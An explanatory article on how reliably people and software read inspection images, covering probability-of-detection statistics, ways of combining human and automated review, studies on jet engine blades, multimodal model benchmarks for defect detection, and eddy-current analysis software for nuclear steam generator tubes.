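# Automated and human analysis of inspection images: reliability, speed, cost and human review

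## How inspection images are read and how reliability is measured

An inspection image is a picture or signal display made to reveal a defect or a disease. Examples include X-rays of welds and breasts, ultrasound scans, photographs of retinas or medicine vials, and eddy-current traces, which show how a metal part disturbs the currents that a coil induces in it. The readers who judge these images are radiologists in hospitals and inspectors or analysts in factories, power stations and aircraft hangars. Simple software has shared the work for decades, and programs that learn from examples now do readings that once needed a trained person.

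Comparing people with software at reading inspection images takes care because most inspected objects are sound, some defects barely show in the image, and any reader can find more defects by raising the alarm more often. A claim that one reader is better than another therefore needs several measurements, and usually a judgment about how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What a reader does

Reading an image can involve finding, classifying, sizing and deciding. Tian, Maitra and colleagues (2017) describe these tasks for vibrothermography in *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images*. In this method, a pulse of sound or ultrasound shakes a metal part, the faces of any crack rub together and warm up, and an infrared camera records the heat. The reader looks for a hot spot, works out whether it comes from a crack or from noise, and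 estimates the size of the crack. A part with a crack above a set size is repaired or replaced. A part with a smaller crack may stay in service, and the size of the crack helps determine when the next inspection is due. Software that finds cracks well may still size them badly, so a reliability figure has to be given with the task it applies to.

The simplest programs follow a rule that a person wrote down. One such rule takes the brightest point in the image and flags the part if the brightness exceeds a threshold. A refinement compares the bright spot with its surroundings. An operator draws a small rectangle around the spot and a larger one around that, and the program computes a signal-to-noise ratio:

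SNR = (peak signal − average noise) / (peak noise − average noise)

If the ratio exceeds the threshold, the spot counts as a possible flaw. Tian and colleagues also automated the drawing, using ellipses instead of rectangles. Rules like these give the same result every time, and anyone can check why a part failed.

Thresholds on single points do badly when a defect shows up as a faint pattern with no single bright point. A remark in the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), the most prominent handbook on testing inspection systems, shows why: even if each pixel has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels will contain hundreds of false alarms. People are much better at seeing these faint patterns. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia,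 Meeker and colleagues, 2026) shows X-ray images in which a flaw is easy to see even though its contrast is only 0.3 times the noise, because several hundred pixels all shift slightly in the same direction. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) reports that in ultrasonic testing, human inspectors were so far ahead of amplitude thresholds in demanding cases that people still analysed most of the data, even where machines collected it.

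A learned model is trained on examples instead of following a written rule. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, started with 6,163 photographs from routine bridge inspections. People drew boxes around the cracks, and training adjusted a neural network's weights to bring its boxes closer to theirs. For a new photograph, the network returns boxes with confidence scores, and only boxes that score above a threshold count. Its most common false positives are dark lines that resemble cracks. Nobody can tell from the weights why it flags one dark line and passes another, and its performance depends on how closely new images resemble the training images. A different camera, population or type of defect can lower performance without any visible sign, a problem called distribution shift.

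### Counting errors and pricing them

Scoring any reader requires ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what was there. This can come from cutting a part open or following a patient for long enough. In *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023) reviewed a 1973 trial in which five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium panels. The experimenters then measured the cracks by destructive analysis, which provides about the best ground truth possible. But they included no panels without cracks, so the trial could not measure how often an inspector would have rejected a sound panel. The Department of Defense now recommends at least three times as many unflawed inspection sites as flawed ones.

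Sensitivity is the share of defective items that a reader flags. Specificity is the share of sound items that the reader passes. A flag on a sound item is a false call, or in medicine a false positive. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that are defective.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 items, 100 are defective, a prevalence of 1%. Reader A, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, finds 80 defects, misses 20, and makes 198 false calls among the 9,900 sound items. Reader B, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94%, finds 90 defects, misses 10, and makes 594 false calls.

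Overall accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is 97.8% for A and 94.0% for B. It is a poor guide to reliability because a reader who passed every item without looking would score 99%. Kompanets and colleagues cite a test on concrete bridges in which an algorithm was about 90% accurate but mistook most surface irregularities for cracks.

The share of flags that are correct is more informative for whoever has to act on them. It is 29% for A and 13% for B. This share depends on how common defects are as well as on the reader. In an example from the Department of Defense, an inspection with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity covers 10,000 parts, of which 30 are defective. It finds 27 of the defective parts and wrongly flags 997 sound ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged parts have a defect.

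Deciding whether A or B is the better reader also requires knowing what each kind of error costs. If a miss costs M and a false call costs F, A's errors cost 20M + 198F and B's cost 10M + 594F. B is cheaper when a miss costs more than 39.6 times as much as a false call, and A is cheaper otherwise. For a crack that could burst an engine disk, the ratio is easily that high if a false call means only a second look, but it may not be if every false call scraps an expensive part. The threshold also depends on prevalence. If better manufacturing cuts the number of defective items in 10,000 from 100 to 10, B is cheaper only when a miss costs more than about 400 times as much as a false call, so A can become the cheaper reader even though neither reader's accuracy has changed.

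A and B might be the same program set to two different thresholds. In an eddy-current example in AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a US Air Force handbook on damage-tolerant design, a threshold of 165 signal counts gives a 90% chance of detecting a crack 13 thousandths of an inch deep. A higher threshold would miss more cracks of that size but produce fewer false calls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-call rate for every possible threshold. The Department of Defense advises engineers not to rely on this curve because it doesn't account for prevalence or flaw size.

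### Probability of detection

Size matters because a single sensitivity figure averages over easy and hard defects. Engineers therefore prefer a probability of detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw as a function of its size *a*. The data can be very simple. Readers inspect specimens with flaws of known size, and the experimenter records a hit or a miss for each. The usual model makes the logarithm of the odds of a hit rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size, which gives

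POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln a)))

Here b0 shifts the curve towards smaller or larger flaws and b1 sets its steepness. A computer fits both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed hits and misses most probable. With b0 = 0, b1 = 4 and size in millimetres, the reader finds about 6% of half-millimetre flaws, 50% of one-millimetre flaws and 94% of two-millimetre flaws. The same reader would have a sensitivity of 94% in a test that used only two-millimetre flaws, but 50% in a test with equal numbers of half-millimetre and two-millimetre flaws.

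The flaw size with a 90% chance of detection is called a90. In this model it equals exp((ln 9 − b0)/b1), or 1.73 mm in the example. A trial uses a limited number of flaws, so its estimate of a90 could be too low by chance. Engineers therefore report an upper 95% confidence bound, a90/95, which would lie above the true a90 in about 95 of 100 similar trials. According to the Department of Defense, the purpose is to establish the largest crack the system can miss, because designers have to assume that a crack of that size is already in the part. The 90 and 95 values have become standard, though Parker and colleagues searched fifty years of NASA records and found no documented reason for them.

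The Department of Defense's guidance calls for at least 60 flaws in a hit/miss trial. Some programmes use a shortcut, the 29-out-of-29 rule, which tests only one flaw size. According to AFGROW, flaws so large that everyone finds them, or so small that no one does, contribute little information. The technical standard published by ASTM (2023) requires that the experimenter can measure flaw size accurately and that size and detection are related. A curve applies only to the procedure that produced it. A qualification is a formal demonstration that equipment, procedure and readers together meet a required performance, and a later change to any of them calls for fresh evidence.

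The formula can also be applied to software. Kompanets and colleagues used it to test their crack detector on 239 photographs kept out of the network's training data, in which inspectors' marks on the steel showed the length of the crack. The detector did better than published estimates for visual inspection on cracks shorter than 150 mm. However, the comparison favours the software, because inspectors had already found and marked every crack and someone had photographed it, whereas an inspector on a bridge has to search the whole structure.

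### Estimating the human part of the curve

For some inspections, engineers can build the curve from signal strength alone, which takes fewer specimens. Virkkunen and colleagues decided against this method when comparing people and software because signal strength doesn't reflect the inspector's judgement. Hit-and-miss results do reflect it, but they don't show whether a miss was due to a difficult flaw, a weak inspector or an inspector having a bad day. To separate these causes, the same people have to inspect the same flaws more than once.

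Xia and colleagues ran such an experiment on simulated X-rays of a weld. A physics program generated images containing 105 cracks, between zero and three per image, so the ground truth was exact. Five inspectors, two of them beginners, examined all the images twice, about a week apart, in a fresh random order and at the same computer. The resulting 1,050 hits or misses are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same 105 cracks. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a barrel of apples. If five inspectors agree that one apple is red, we know no more about the proportion of red apples in the barrel than we did after the first inspection.

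The statistical model handles this by supposing that every viewing has a hidden threshold, the crack depth that would only just be visible on that occasion:

threshold = μ + flaw effect + inspector effect + flaw-inspector effect + repeat error

The inspector scores a hit when the crack is deeper than the threshold. A positive flaw effect means an awkward crack, one under a thick part of the weld for example, and a positive inspector effect means a weaker inspector. The average threshold μ came out at 33.4 microns. The standard deviations were 14.9 microns between flaws, 4.1 between inspectors, 0.8 for particular pairings of flaw and inspector, and 2.1 between repeat viewings. Xia and colleagues used a normal curve in place of the logistic one, so the four variances simply add up, and the POD for a randomly chosen inspector is

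POD(x) = Φ((x − μ) / s), with s² = 14.9² + 4.1² + 0.8² + 2.1²

where x is crack depth and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives s of about 15.6 microns and an a90 of about 53 microns.

About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the cracks and their surroundings, and only about 2% from the same person seeing the same image differently a week later. Inspectors still differed enough to matter, with a gap of about 6 microns of crack depth between Inspectors 1 and 4. Five people are too few to estimate the spread between inspectors precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 16 microns. Viewing conditions also mattered, and they may be less controlled in real workplaces. In early sessions, inspectors could adjust how the detector's grey levels appeared on the screen, and they missed so many more flaws that the researchers fixed the settings and started again.

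A detection curve averaged across inspectors can hide one who performs poorly. NASA deals with this either by making every inspector pass a demonstration or by using a flaw size that 95% of inspectors should find with the usual 90/95 reliability, written a90/95/95. Parker and colleagues reanalysed the 1973 data behind some of those sizes with modern methods and found the sizes generally too optimistic. The panels used in 1973 had also been chemically etched, which left many cracks visible to the naked eye.

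### Five ways to arrange the review

Organisations usually combine a person with a program rather than replace one with the other, and the combination has its own sensitivity and specificity. Now suppose that reader A is an inspector and reader B is software.

| Arrangement | Defects found (of 100) | False calls (of 9,900) | Images a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 198 | 10,000 |
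| B alone | 90 | 594 | 0 |
| A and B read everything; either flag counts | 98 | 780 | 10,000 |
| A and B read everything; both must flag | 72 | 12 | 10,000 |
| A person reviews only B's flags | 81 | 59 | 684 |

**Double reading** means that two readers judge every image independently and a further step settles their disagreements. If a flag from either reader is enough, a defect escapes only when both miss it. When one reader misses 20% of defects, the other misses 10%, and their errors are independent, both miss 2 defects in 100, so sensitivity rises to 98%. However, this rule also produces 780 false calls. A third reader who reviews the disagreements, here 26 defects and 768 sound items, can remove many of the false calls but may also dismiss some of the 26 defects.

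The 98% figure assumes that A and B miss defects independently, which is unlikely because a defect that one reader misses is often hard to see. A second reader can catch a defect that the first missed through inattention, but not one that left almost no trace in the image. If the correlation between A's misses and B's misses is one third, both readers miss 6 defects and joint sensitivity drops to 94%. At worst, all 10 of B's misses are among A's 20, and A adds only false calls to B's results. The weld experiment suggests how strong the effect can be between people, since its variances imply a correlation of about 0.91 between two inspectors' thresholds for the same crack. Two inspectors who each have a 90% chance of finding a crack of a given depth would then find about 93% of such cracks between them, compared with 99% if their misses were independent.

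Software might miss different defects than people do, which would make it more useful to an inspector than a second person. In one case study that Kompanets and colleagues cite, an inspector found 60% of cracks alone and 90% with a program's help. But a model trained on human annotations may well miss the same defects the annotators missed. Finding out requires testing people and the software on the same images.

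**Triage** uses software to sort images by risk, which determines how much human reading each one gets. Tian and colleagues designed their program to take out the images that clearly do or do not show a flaw and leave the doubtful ones to experts, who get tired and miss flaws when almost every image is clean. In a milder version, two people read the 684 items that B flags and one person reads the other 9,316. This takes 10,684 human readings, compared with 20,000 if two people read everything. If each person performs like A and all errors are independent, the sensitivity is about 94%, compared with 96% when two people read every image. One person still reads the 10 defects that B rated as low risk.

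In **flagged-only review**, people see only the images the software has flagged. Suppose the reviewer keeps 90% of B's true flags and 10% of its false ones. Of B's 90 detected defects, 81 remain, along with about 59 of its 594 false calls. Compared with A working alone, this finds one more defect, makes 139 fewer false calls, and requires reading 684 images instead of 10,000. But the 10 defects that B missed never reach a person, so no reviewer can raise the sensitivity above 90%. Catching more of them requires lowering the software's threshold, which also sends more false flags to the reviewer. The reviewer's 90% and 10% rates are also assumptions, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong) or the rarity of real defects could change both.

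In **autonomous reading with audit of a sample**, the software's result takes effect before anyone has checked it, and people later read a sample to see whether the software still performs well. Because defects are rare, this audit is a weak safeguard against misses. B passes 9,316 items, 10 of them defective. An audit of 500 passed items has a 58% chance of including none of the 10. If a change in the equipment tripled B's misses to 30, the audit would still find none of them about one time in five, even if the auditor never missed a defect. Regular tests with known defects measure sensitivity far more efficiently, provided the defects resemble those that occur in service.

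**Automation that permits fewer human inspections** keeps both readers but changes how often each is used. Two rounds by inspector A, with independent errors, would find 96 of 100 defects that persist between rounds. Replacing one of those rounds with a pass by program B raises that to 98. More passes by B add less than they would if its errors were independent, because it tends to miss the same defect again unless the defect has grown. For a type of defect that B cannot detect, replacing one of the two human rounds cuts the number found from 96 to 80, however well B detects other types.

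## Jet engine blades: people and software on the same parts

Researchers seldom give people and machines the same industrial parts to inspect. In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, Aust and Pons (2022) found only one earlier example in visual quality inspection, a 1983 test on small steel cylinders. The machine detected most faults but was inconsistent about which ones justified rejecting a cylinder, and the human inspectors did better overall. Aust and Pons compared people and machines on compressor blades from the V2500, an airliner engine.

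Runway debris and birds can damage these blades. Inspectors first look for damage with a borescope, a tube with a camera and a light at its end, which they push into the assembled engine. If they find something critical, mechanics take the engine apart and inspectors examine the blades one at a time on a bench. Most damage is on the edges and tip, and includes nicks, dents, tears, bends, and tips that have curled over or rubbed. Dents in the broad face of the blade, called airfoil dents, are rarer.

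### Fifty staff and three machines

The participants were fifty employees of a Christchurch engine maintenance shop, which also funded the research. Eighteen were inspectors, sixteen were engineers who inspect parts occasionally, and sixteen were assembly workers who check parts for handling damage.

For bench inspection, Aust and Pons used 118 photographs of single blades and an image-processing program written by the Canterbury group. The program traces the outline of a blade, compares it with a model of an undamaged one, and draws a box around any difference. For borescope inspection, they used 20 stills from borescope videos and a commercial prototype, a learned model whose training and inner workings they did not know. They also tested a 3D scanner on 26 actual blades. The scanner projects patterns of light onto a blade, calculates its shape from how the patterns distort, and colours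 any deviation from the ideal shape red. The human results for those 26 blades come from *Comparison of Visual and Visual–Tactile Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021), in which only six people examined them by eye and fingertip.

Aust, Pons and Mitrovic (2021), in *Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance of Aircraft Engine Blades*, collected 524 blades, selected 53 defective and 27 sound ones, and photographed them, some several times. A bench inspector and a borescope inspector, neither of whom took part in the test, set the ground truth by identifying the safety-critical defects in the images. Any flaw these experts could not see was treated as absent, so software could not get credit for finding it.

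### Detection and false calls

| Material | Reader | Overall accuracy | Time per blade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | People | 76.2% | 15.0 s |
| Photographs | Image-processing program | 48.8% | 0.2 s |
| Borescope stills | People | 63.8% | 20.7 s |
| Borescope stills | Learned model | 47.4% | 0.025 s |
| Actual blades | People | 84.0% | 22.1 s |
| Actual blades | 3D scanner | 100% | 55 s |

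The image-processing program found 42.2% of the defects and rejected 27.8% of the sound blades, so it was only modestly better than flagging blades at random. People found far more defects. On photographs that the researchers had graded by severity, they detected 72% of the slightest defects, 93% of moderate ones and 99% of severe ones.

People also made more false calls than either program. On the borescope stills, their false-call rate was twice the learned model's. On photographs, Aust, Pons and Mitrovic found that people wrongly rejected sound blades 78% of the time when the paper behind the blade was green and 52% when it was yellow. They suggest that people made so many false calls because aviation staff reject a part when in doubt and because the participants knew someone was recording their performance.

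The 84.0% for people with blades in their hands is overall accuracy, although Aust and Pons in places describe it as a detection rate. The detailed results imply that 21 of the 26 blades were defective. The six people found about 90% of the defects and wrongly rejected 43% of the sound blades. The scanner's advantage was therefore larger in false calls, though that comparison rests on only five sound blades. The scanner's perfect score is also weak evidence, because a scanner that misses one such defect in ten would still have an 11% chance of finding all 21.

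### Consistency, time and cost

*Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022), also by Aust and Pons, reports an experiment in which the fifty employees saw 26 photographs twice in random order. On average, a person gave the same verdict both times for 82.5% of the blades. All fifty gave the same verdict at both viewings for only 4 of the 26 (15.4%). The comparison with machines gives this figure as the rate at which people agree with each other. That makes people look worse than they were, because unanimity becomes less likely with each person added. For two people, the figure was 65.4%.

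Inspectors can also be consistent and still judge poorly. One participant gave the same verdicts both times but rejected 12 of the 18 sound blades. Twenty of the fifty participants met the standard that Aust and Pons applied to misses and false calls.

The two programs and the scanner were all perfectly consistent. This means little for the programs, because the researchers gave them the same image files twice. A fairer test would use new photographs of the same blades, with slightly different light and position. The scanner, however, gave the same results when the researchers scanned the blades again.

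The programs' times don't include taking the photographs. The scanner's 55 seconds don't include setup, which Aust and Pons say can take up to four times as long as the processing. For a thousand blades, people would need about 6 hours, while the scanner would need about 15 hours plus up to 61 hours of setup. However, the test understates how long people would take in a real workshop, where a larger share of blades are sound. With a blade in their hands, people took about 38 seconds to inspect a sound one and 10 seconds to inspect a torn one.

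Aust and Pons give no cost per blade, saying only that scanning is not always economically viable. Instead, they rated each option from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy, speed, flexibility and compliance, using weights they set with the maintenance company. The scanner scored 381 points, the learned model 328, people 319 and the image-processing program 241. The learned model outscored people despite being much less accurate, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights. Aust and Pons present the ranking as a demonstration of the method and warn against generalising from it.

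### Which defects each reader found

People were best at finding damage that stands out. In the photographs, they found every nick, 95.5% of tears and 89% of curled tips, but only 19% of airfoil dents. On turbine blades, which the researchers added to cover heat damage, they found only 11% of cracks, a dangerous defect. The cracked blade also had an obvious burn, and some people marked the burn and stopped searching. They would still have taken the blade out of service, but because of the burn rather than the crack.

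Nineteen of the fifty people missed the dent in one photograph. Eye tracking showed that four of them never looked at the damaged area, eight glanced across it without pausing, and seven studied it but judged it acceptable. Software that draws a box around a suspicious spot could help the first twelve, but the other seven needed a better idea of what counts as a defect. Professional inspectors searched more systematically than the engineers and assembly workers, but were more accurate only on the slightest defects.

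The image-processing program found every curled tip, while people missed 11% of them. The program examines only the blade's outline, which a curled tip changes sharply, so it did worst on airfoil dents, which lie inside the outline. It also often missed gentle dents along the edge, and dirt on the edges caused most of its false calls. The learned model was about as good as people at finding tears, but its detection rates for nicks and dents were 50% below people's, and it found no bends. It did badly in poor light and in the corners of the picture, and it sometimes marked harmless deposits while missing real damage that looked similar.

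The scanner outperformed people most on bends, dents and nicks, which change the blade's shape but can be hard to see or feel. It also measures the damage, which is useful because Aust and Donskoy (2025) describe manual measurement of engine parts as slow and likely to vary between operators. But the scanner cannot work inside an assembled engine, and Aust and Pons did not test it on blades with built-up deposits, which might register as changes in shape.

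### How far the comparison can be trusted

The sample had far too many defects. About 78% of the 118 photographs showed a defective blade, as calculated from the program's accuracy, detection rate and false-call rate. Someone who rejected every blade without looking would therefore have scored about 78%, roughly the same as the people. In a batch with 1% defective blades, the program's accuracy would rise to 72%. If people passed 60% of sound blades, as the six participants did when they worked from photographs, their accuracy would fall to about 60%. The program would then score higher than the people, even though it would still miss most of the defects. However, people would probably reject fewer sound blades if they knew that defects were rare. Aust, Pons and Mitrovic suspect that the skewed sample made the participants too ready to reject.

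Working from photographs put people at a disadvantage. The six participants in Aust, Mitrovic and Pons scored 70.5% from photographs, 76.9% when they could look at the blade itself, and 84.0% when they could also touch it. The detailed results imply that their detection rate rose from 73% to 90%, while their false calls hardly changed. The gain may be smaller in general, since people scored 82.6% on some of the photographs in the larger experiment. The learned model was also at a disadvantage, because in normal use it would process 30 to 60 video frames of each blade and so have many chances to detect a defect.

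Each program also ran at only one setting. The learned model found fewer defects than people and made fewer false calls, as expected with a high threshold. A lower threshold might have narrowed the gap in detection. The image-processing program's results depended heavily on the choice of blades. It had found 83% of defects on a set with only edge damage, photographed from the two most favourable angles. Both programs are now old, since one follows written rules and the other was a prototype in early 2022, so their scores are weak evidence about current software.

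### Newer models on defect photographs

Researchers have continued to work on learned detectors for engine blades. In *A data-driven approach for automatic aircraft engine borescope inspection defect detection*, for example, Schaller, Li and Jenkins (2025) trained a compact object detector on borescope images that they collected from public sources and annotated. However, a recent comparison with people is available only for photographs of other manufactured goods and for general-purpose multimodal models, which accept pictures and text and answer in words.

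The usual test is MMAD, a large set of multiple-choice questions about such photographs. *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 averages 89.3% and 82.3% on two of MMAD's photograph collections, compared with 78.8% and 73.4% for Gemini 2.5. Specialised models have reached similar levels. *AD-Copilot* (2026) reports 82.3% for one that also beat human experts on several types of task.

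But an inspector's main job is to decide whether a part is defective, and MMAD also includes questions about what the object is, where the damage is and what it looks like. In *InspectorGPT* (2026), a specialised model averages 82.4% over all question types but only 73.9% on whether the item is defective, where guessing would be right about half the time. Two other specialised models were better at describing defects than the general model they were built from, but worse at deciding whether a defect was present. *RobustMAD* (2026) adds that real inspectors don't get a list of possible answers.

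Results are worse when models must simply judge whether an item is defective. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models, without task-specific training, on 2,021 drone photographs of power-line equipment, 766 of them showing defects. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 42.0% to 74.3%. The smallest models flagged 60% to 70% of the sound items. Most of the larger ones flagged fewer than 5% of them but missed 40% to 65% of the defects. Neither group would be much use for inspection without further training or a different threshold.

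One cause is that photographs of factory defects are rare in the web data used to train general image models, as *Beyond CLIP* (2026) points out. Another is that a defect in one product can be normal in another. A fine crack is serious in a road, but a similar line in granite may be natural texture. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyClaw*, therefore had general-purpose models list suspicious features and then try to rule each one out by comparing it with pictures of sound items. Across twelve kinds of image, from factory goods to medical scans, this raised the average AUROC of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 6.2 percentage points. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a random defective image a higher score than a random sound one. The method used about three model calls per image instead of one.

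Yao, Qian and colleagues concluded in *MMR-AD* (April 2026) that the best general-purpose models still fell far short of industrial requirements. Gemini 3's lead over Gemini 2.5 suggests that such models are improving quickly, at least on multiple-choice questions.

### What a claim of 99% accuracy leaves out

Vendors often advertise 99% accuracy for their machines and contrast it with 70% to 80% for people. *The Case for Machine Vision vs. Human Vision*, from the Association for Advancing Automation, for example, cites the human figure to argue for replacing inspectors. That figure is for inspecting assembled circuit boards, which are crowded and have many acceptable variations. A 99% score on clean images of a simpler part does not show that a machine is more accurate than those inspectors.

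Scores can vary widely with the choice of examples, even on the same kind of part. In *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026), one model's balanced accuracy ranges from 66.8% on one set of photographs to 95.4% on another. The proportion of defective parts also affects simple accuracy. If 1% of parts are defective, a machine that passes every part is correct for 99% of them.

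A detection claim also needs a stated threshold and counting rule. One small model in the power-line test never called a defective item normal, but it gave no verdict on 20.1% of the defective items. The model in *InspectorGPT* that scored 73.9% on whether an item is defective also has an AUROC of 96.9% on a standard set of factory photographs. AUROC needs no threshold, but a factory has to pick one before anyone can count misses and false calls. With video, it also matters whether the vendor counts frames or parts. If frames were independent, a detector with a 10% chance of noticing a defect in any one frame would catch it at least once in 30 frames 96% of the time. Under the same assumption, a false-call rate of 1% per frame would grow to 26% per blade.

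The accuracy figure also depends on who decided which parts were defective. If inspectors labelled the test images, 99% accuracy means the machine agreed with inspectors 99% of the time. A vendor who also says inspectors are right only 70% to 80% of the time gives reason to doubt those labels, unless several experts or a physical measurement corrected them.

Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method* credits its software with "exceptional precision" in analysing turbine-blade images, but an airline could evaluate that claim only if it knew the test set, the threshold and the source of the labels. GE Aerospace describes a more limited role for its AI-enabled camera, which counts and indexes the blades as they turn past while technicians decide whether each one is fit for service. If an airline wanted software to make that decision, it would need to test both the software and its own inspectors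 on the same blades, much as drug manufacturers do before a machine replaces people.

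## Steam generator tubes in nuclear plants: software in place of analysts

Nuclear plants have used software to read inspection data since the early 1980s. In steam generator inspections, it has replaced one or both of the teams of analysts who used to read every tube's record. Commercial software and eleven teams of industry analysts have also read the same data from a few hundred flaws, a much larger comparison than any made with engine blades.

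In a pressurised-water reactor, the core heats water that flows through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator. Heat passes through the tube walls to a separate supply of water, which boils into steam that drives the turbines. The tube walls are the thinnest part of the boundary around the reactor's own water, and a tube that cracks or wears through lets radioactive water into the steam system. Plants inspect the tubes during shutdowns and plug any badly damaged ones. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asked every operator to explain its inspections because it doubted whether earlier ones had examined the tubes properly (NRC, 2004).

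A crew pulls an eddy-current probe through each tube. The usual type, a bobbin probe, has coils wound around its own axis and records several frequencies at once. Analysts look at a signal's voltage, which shows how strongly something has disturbed the currents, and its phase angle, the direction in which it swings on the screen. The angle depends on how deep a flaw is and which surface it started from. On one typical calibration, 40 degrees indicates a hole through the wall. For flaws that started at the outer surface, 75 degrees indicates a depth of 75% of the wall, and 115 degrees a depth of 39%. Angles below 40 degrees indicate flaws that started at the inner surface, and dents usually appear near 180 degrees.

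Traditionally, a primary and a secondary team of analysts each read every trace, and a resolution analyst settled disagreements. If a signal was doubtful, the crew examined it more closely with a rotating probe.

Analysts find nothing in most of the data they read. An NRC review covered 577,070 tubes placed in service by the end of 2004, all made of Alloy 690, a material common in replacement generators. Operators had plugged only 333 of them (0.06%), about two-thirds of those before the generators began operating, and nobody had found a crack. Zetec (2016), which sells analysis software, gives analyst fatigue and a worsening shortage of qualified analysts as reasons to automate.

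### From trace to verdict

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory studied Zetec's Computer Data Screening, a program that many plants used. They finished in 2012, and the NRC published the results in 2016 as *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*. The program follows written rules, as did the conventional rival products.

To calibrate, the crew first runs the probe through a sample tube with holes of known depth. This sets the scale for voltages and angles and lets the program convert an angle into a depth.

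The program then works out which part of the tube each stretch of the trace comes from, because each region has its own rules. It uses a table of the expected positions of landmarks such as the support plates, which hold the tubes in place, and the tubesheet, the thick plate that grips the tube ends. It searches for these landmarks in a low-frequency channel (20 kHz in the Argonne study), where steel outside the tube gives a large signal and flaws in the tube wall give a small one.

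Next, the program suppresses signals that could hide a flaw. A support plate produces a signal at both 400 and 100 kHz, and combining the two channels in the right proportions cancels most of that signal while leaving much of the signal from a flaw. A filter removes slow drift.

The remaining signals must exceed a voltage threshold, which Argonne initially set at 0.3 volts for the free span, the stretches of tube between supports. The program remeasures each peak above the threshold, often in more than one channel, and reports it only if its voltage, phase angle and estimated depth all fall within set limits.

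An analyst can write several such rule sets for the same stretch of tube, and the program reports any signal that meets all the conditions in at least one of them. Adding a rule set can therefore only increase the number of reported signals, and adding a condition to an existing set can only reduce it. How well the program analyzes the signals depends partly on the skill of the person who sets it up.

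### Eleven teams and one program

Argonne built a mock steam generator with 400 straight tubes, each made of nine test sections about 30 cm long. Five levels of the bundle represented free span, three represented support plates and one represented the tubesheet. The builders added dents, sludge and magnetic deposits, some of them on tubes without flaws, and made 311 flaws, most of them by corrosion in the laboratory. Specialists from industry, Argonne and the NRC checked that the signals from the cracks looked like those from real generators.

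| Type of flaw | Up to 50% of wall | 51–80% of wall | 81–100% of wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion cracks from the outer surface | 32 | 42 | 106 |
| Corrosion cracks from the inner surface | 13 | 24 | 45 |
| Intergranular attack | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Wear or wastage | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fatigue cracks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Machined slots | 7 | 13 | 1 |

Intergranular attack is corrosion that spreads along the boundaries between the metal's grains instead of forming a clean crack. Half the flaws extended through more than 80% of the wall's thickness, because the researchers wanted the most certainty about the most dangerous flaws. They knew where they had put the flaws, but they estimated many of the depths using a more elaborate analysis of eddy-current data. They had tested that analysis by cutting open 36 samples.

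The results for human analysts come from NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009). Each team had a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst, and an Argonne proctor observed them. The teams had a better than 95% chance of detecting a crack severe enough to leak or burst at three times the normal pressure difference. Their false-call rate with the bobbin probe was about 2% at support plates and 0.1% in the free span. It was 44% for inner-surface cracks in dents, because analysts flag signals there liberally and then use the rotating probe to decide which are cracks. Most teams performed similarly, but the gap between the best and worst teams on inner-surface cracks at support plates was far too large to be due to chance.

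The Argonne researchers tuned the software's rules on 25 of the tubes, with help from a two-day workshop at Zetec, and then ran the program on the whole bundle. They compared a basic setup, which used one rule set for flaws in each region, to a fuller setup that used several.

| Region | Rule sets for flaws | False calls | Detection of cracks compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support plates | One | 49 | Below the eleven teams and an expert |
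| Support plates | Several | 93 | Above the eleven teams and the expert |
| Free span | One | 81 | Above the teams, close to the expert |
| Free span | Two | 175 | Slightly higher again |

The comparisons in the last column come from curves of POD against crack depth, with the eleven teams' results pooled into one curve. At the support plates, the differences between the curves were small compared with the spread among the human teams. The basic setup missed 23 flaws there and the fuller one missed 12. The 11 extra flaws were nearly all at dented plates, and finding them added 44 false calls, or four per flaw. In the free span, a second rule set added 94 false calls and improved detection only slightly.

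The NRC study concludes that software can match or beat manual analysis if users tolerate more false calls, but the increase is large. The bundle had roughly 1,900 sound free-span sections, so a human false-call rate of 0.1% means about two false calls per team, while the program made 81 or 175. The program's totals are somewhat inflated because they include repeated calls on the same spot and calls on magnetic markers that a real generator wouldn't have. Even so, the gap is too large to tell whether the software was better at distinguishing flaws from noise or was just set to flag more.

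Other details also favour the software. The final test included the tubes used to tune it. When fitting the curves, the researchers gave the software a false-call rate taken from the human results, which hides part of the difference between the two. The expert did not read the data entirely blind, so the expert's curve may also overstate performance.

Plants can reasonably accept extra false calls, because a false call leads first to a second look by an analyst and perhaps a pass with the rotating probe, whereas a missed crack may grow until the next inspection. At support plates, the fuller setup makes four extra false calls for each additional flaw it finds. That is clearly worthwhile, provided the people who check its calls don't start dismissing real flaws.

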